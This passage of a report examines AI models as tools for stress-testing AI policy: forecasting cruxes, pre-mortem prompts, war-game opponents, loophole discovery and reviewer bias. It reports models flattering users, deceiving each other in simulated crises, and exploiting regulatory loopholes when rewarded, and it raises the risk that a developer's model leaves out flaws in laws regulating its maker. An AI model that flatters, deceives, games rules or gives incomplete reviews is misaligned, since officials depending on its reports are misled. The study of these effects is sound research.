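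Reber and colleagues studied forecasts, where disagreement between two runs can be measured as the difference between their numbers. They leave open how to find the cruxes of a plan. One way to start is to turn the plan into a forecast, as in the example, but the result will depend on which outcome the planner chooses.

### Scoring a model's questions against a market

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) compared models' cruxes with real events. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a betting site where a question's price is roughly the probability bettors give it. For each question, eight models each read up to ten news articles and wrote one crux, a yes-or-no question that would be settled within a given 30 days and whose answer should change people's minds about the main question. Another model worked out when each crux's answer became known, and Dai and colleagues compared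 the main question's average price in the 24 hours before and after.

If the price moves from p to p′, the crux scores

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) bits.

The score is zero if the price doesn't move, and one bit if it goes from 50% to certainty. If the market's prices are well calibrated, the average over many questions estimates how much uncertainty the answers remove.

| | Average score in bits | Equivalent move from a price of 50% |
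|---|---|---|
| A moment chosen at random | 0.007 | To about 55% |
| The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | To about 57% |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | To about 71% |

Only the three strongest models clearly beat the random-moment baseline. The hindsight figure is an unfair target because some of the largest price moves come from surprises or noise. Scores closely tracked general ability, and the models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

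Even these modest questions were useful. When Dai and colleagues gave three other models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions, the average squared error of those models' forecasts fell from 0.198 to 0.176. A planner wouldn't have the answers yet, but would know from the questions what to watch for.

The wording of a signpost matters a lot. In one example, the main question was whether anyone would return the stolen Louvre jewels by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The first question scored 0.135 bits because the arrests moved the market. The second scored 0.002 because the charges came four days later, after bettors had adjusted. In Illinois, a signpost based on the Attorney General suing a developer would be similarly late, because the developer might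 have dismissed a critical auditor months earlier.

This test would be hard to repeat on AI strategy. Few people bet on whether audits will prevent a disaster by 2030, and bettors would first have to agree on how to tell whether audits had prevented one.

### Pre-mortem prompts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a pre-mortem prompt by itself in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a forecast, using 100 questions and four models from 2024. The pre-mortem prompt lowered the average squared error by 0.008, and the models' average errors were between 0.21 and 0.23. The difference was far from statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts tested (p = 0.77). Two other prompts made forecasts clearly worse, including one that encouraged Bayesian reasoning, a formal method of updating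 probabilities.

Unlike the people in Klein's sessions, a model has no career to protect, so a pre-mortem prompt may uncover few unspoken doubts. But models tend to flatter their users. If an official pastes in a draft law and asks for comments, telling the model that the law has already failed might produce a franker answer. Forecasting questions can't test this because they don't involve judging a user's own work. Officials could test it by presenting the same draft sometimes as their own and sometimes as a rival's, with and without the pre-mortem, and counting the serious faults the model reports.

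### Models playing officials

A model can also play the opponent in a war game, and it can do so a thousand times. This helps only if it plays somewhat as the real opponent would. Comparisons with human players have given conflicting results:

- *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and failed to capture differences between opponents.
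- NSI's *Artificial Instinct*, from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes the opposite pattern in a simulated conflict over Taiwan. The people raised the stakes, while the AI played defensively.
- *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work in which the results depended on the model and its role. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

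An organiser therefore can't assume that an off-the-shelf model will criticise a plan too harshly or too leniently, and would have to test it first.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on four crisis simulations that MBA students had already played. Players picked actions from menus of three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students' choices about 17% to 33% of the time. The models matched them 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second.

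Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis grows more complicated, but the study's set-up could explain the difference more simply. The students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again. The published prompt covers both rounds in one answer, so the models apparently had to choose their second moves without learning what had happened after the first. The study also had no second group of students for comparison, and two groups of people might have disagreed just as often.

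The models' explanations are more worrying for anyone who wants to use them as a red cell. All six justified their choices mostly by stability and cooperation and showed little adversarial reasoning. The exercise itself may explain this, however. Solopova and colleagues note that in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, frontier models played opposing leaders, deceived each other and reasoned about what the other side believed.

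NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports on a war game in which an AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés in the Arctic. The attachés and outside experts on Russia then judged whether its behaviour was plausible. This is a sensible check when no Russian officials are available, but it favours behaviour that Western experts expect. It might have given a low score to surprising tactics like those that sank the American fleet in the Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise.

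### Models looking for loopholes

A red cell that plays an AI company needs to find moves that the law permits but its drafters didn't intend. An opponent's temperament matters less here, because lawyers can check whether a loophole exists.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues simulated 32 real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed loopholes in them. They rewarded a model for doing well under these rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes, compared with 54% when they sampled many answers from the same model without further training.

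That is encouraging for regulators, though the model's original training data may have described some of these loopholes, and the loopholes in a new draft law would not have been written about yet. Liu and colleagues also invented 40 sets of rules with planted loopholes. About a third of the distinct strategies that the trained model found in these rules matched none of the planted loopholes. They call these strategies novel, but some may not work, so a person would have to check them. They also found that closing one loophole pushed the model towards subtler ones. In the invented game on the Illinois law, the state's guidance on testing likewise worked for only one turn.

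Other work comes close to attacking a draft AI law. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that exposed a tax loophole, but even larger models were poor at translating legal text into the formal rules the prototype needed. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) covers ways companies might get around the EU's AI Act, but it offers a framework for analysts and doesn't test models as attackers. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), models play a regulator, a developer and a user, but the researchers fix the payoffs in advance, so the models can't discover a gap in a statute.

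Governments have been slow to use such simulations. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) reports no known cases of policymakers making them part of their work, and cites warnings that speculative output can look concrete enough to create misplaced confidence. For example, an official who receives 200 pages of simulated hearings may well come to treat them as real testimony.

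### Mixed teams and shared blind spots

A good argument for Bray's proposal for the Stimson Center, a permanent red team of people assisted by AI, is that people and models contribute different information. A model can read the whole act, every amendment and the laws of other states within hours. But those documents don't reveal that the agency's only AI specialist is about to resign, or that an audit firm plans to send its most junior staff. In the invented pre-mortem on the audit law, the participants supplied those details.

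Adding more models is a poor substitute for adding people if the models miss the same things. Suppose that each of five models misses 40% of a law's weaknesses. If their misses are independent, all five miss only about 1% (0.4^5). But suppose that every model misses the same 20%, perhaps because nobody has written about those weaknesses, and that each independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each model still misses 40% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), but all five together miss slightly more than 20%, and even a hundred models would miss 20%. Adding one person who can spot half of that shared 20% would cut the share missed to about 10%.

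Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Dai and colleagues found that different models wrote similar cruxes for the same question, with an average similarity of 0.75 on a scale where 1 means the same. However, two cruxes on the same topic, such as the Louvre jewels, will resemble each other whoever writes them. The loophole study by Liu and colleagues is weak evidence that repeated use of one model adds little. When they sampled answers without further training, the first ten strategies covered 52% of the known loopholes, and the rest raised this only to 54%.

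As in a pre-mortem, everyone in a mixed team should write their own list before anyone opens the model's. Researchers could test whether this order helps by repeating Gallop's torpedo experiment with three kinds of team: people alone, people who see a model's list at the start, and people who see it after writing their own.

### When the reviewer's maker is the one being regulated

Officials who use a commercial model to look for weaknesses in an AI law are relying on a product of the industry that the law regulates. Suppose Illinois asks a developer's model to review an amendment that would require audits every six months. The developer chose the model's training data and decided which requests it should refuse, and those choices could bias the review even if the developer didn't intend it. For instance, a rule meant to stop the model from helping lawbreakers might also stop it from explaining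 how a company could mislead an auditor. Liu and colleagues found that refusals depended heavily on framing. Models mostly refused openly harmful requests but rarely objected when the task looked like ordinary optimisation.

The bias could also favour regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a legal waiting period for new models, and an official might use Anthropic's own model to look for flaws in that proposal.

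As with Team B, officials can check each flaw that a biased reviewer reports. The conflict of interest matters more for what the model leaves out and for any overall verdict that a law is sound or unworkable. A short list of flaws from a developer's model is therefore weak evidence that a law has few flaws.

Using models from several developers helps if the developers' interests differ, but they may all prefer cheap audits. The state could also run a model with open weights on its own computers. That would keep the draft and the list of loopholes that worry the state off a regulated company's servers, although a developer trained that model too.

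A better check is for officials to rewrite the amendment so that it covers chemical plants instead of AI developers, keep everything else as similar as possible, and give both versions to the model several times. Some differences in the results would be legitimate because the industries differ. But if the model regularly finds twelve ways around the rules for chemical plants and only five around the same rules for AI developers, the state should ask somebody else to look for loopholes the model may have left out.
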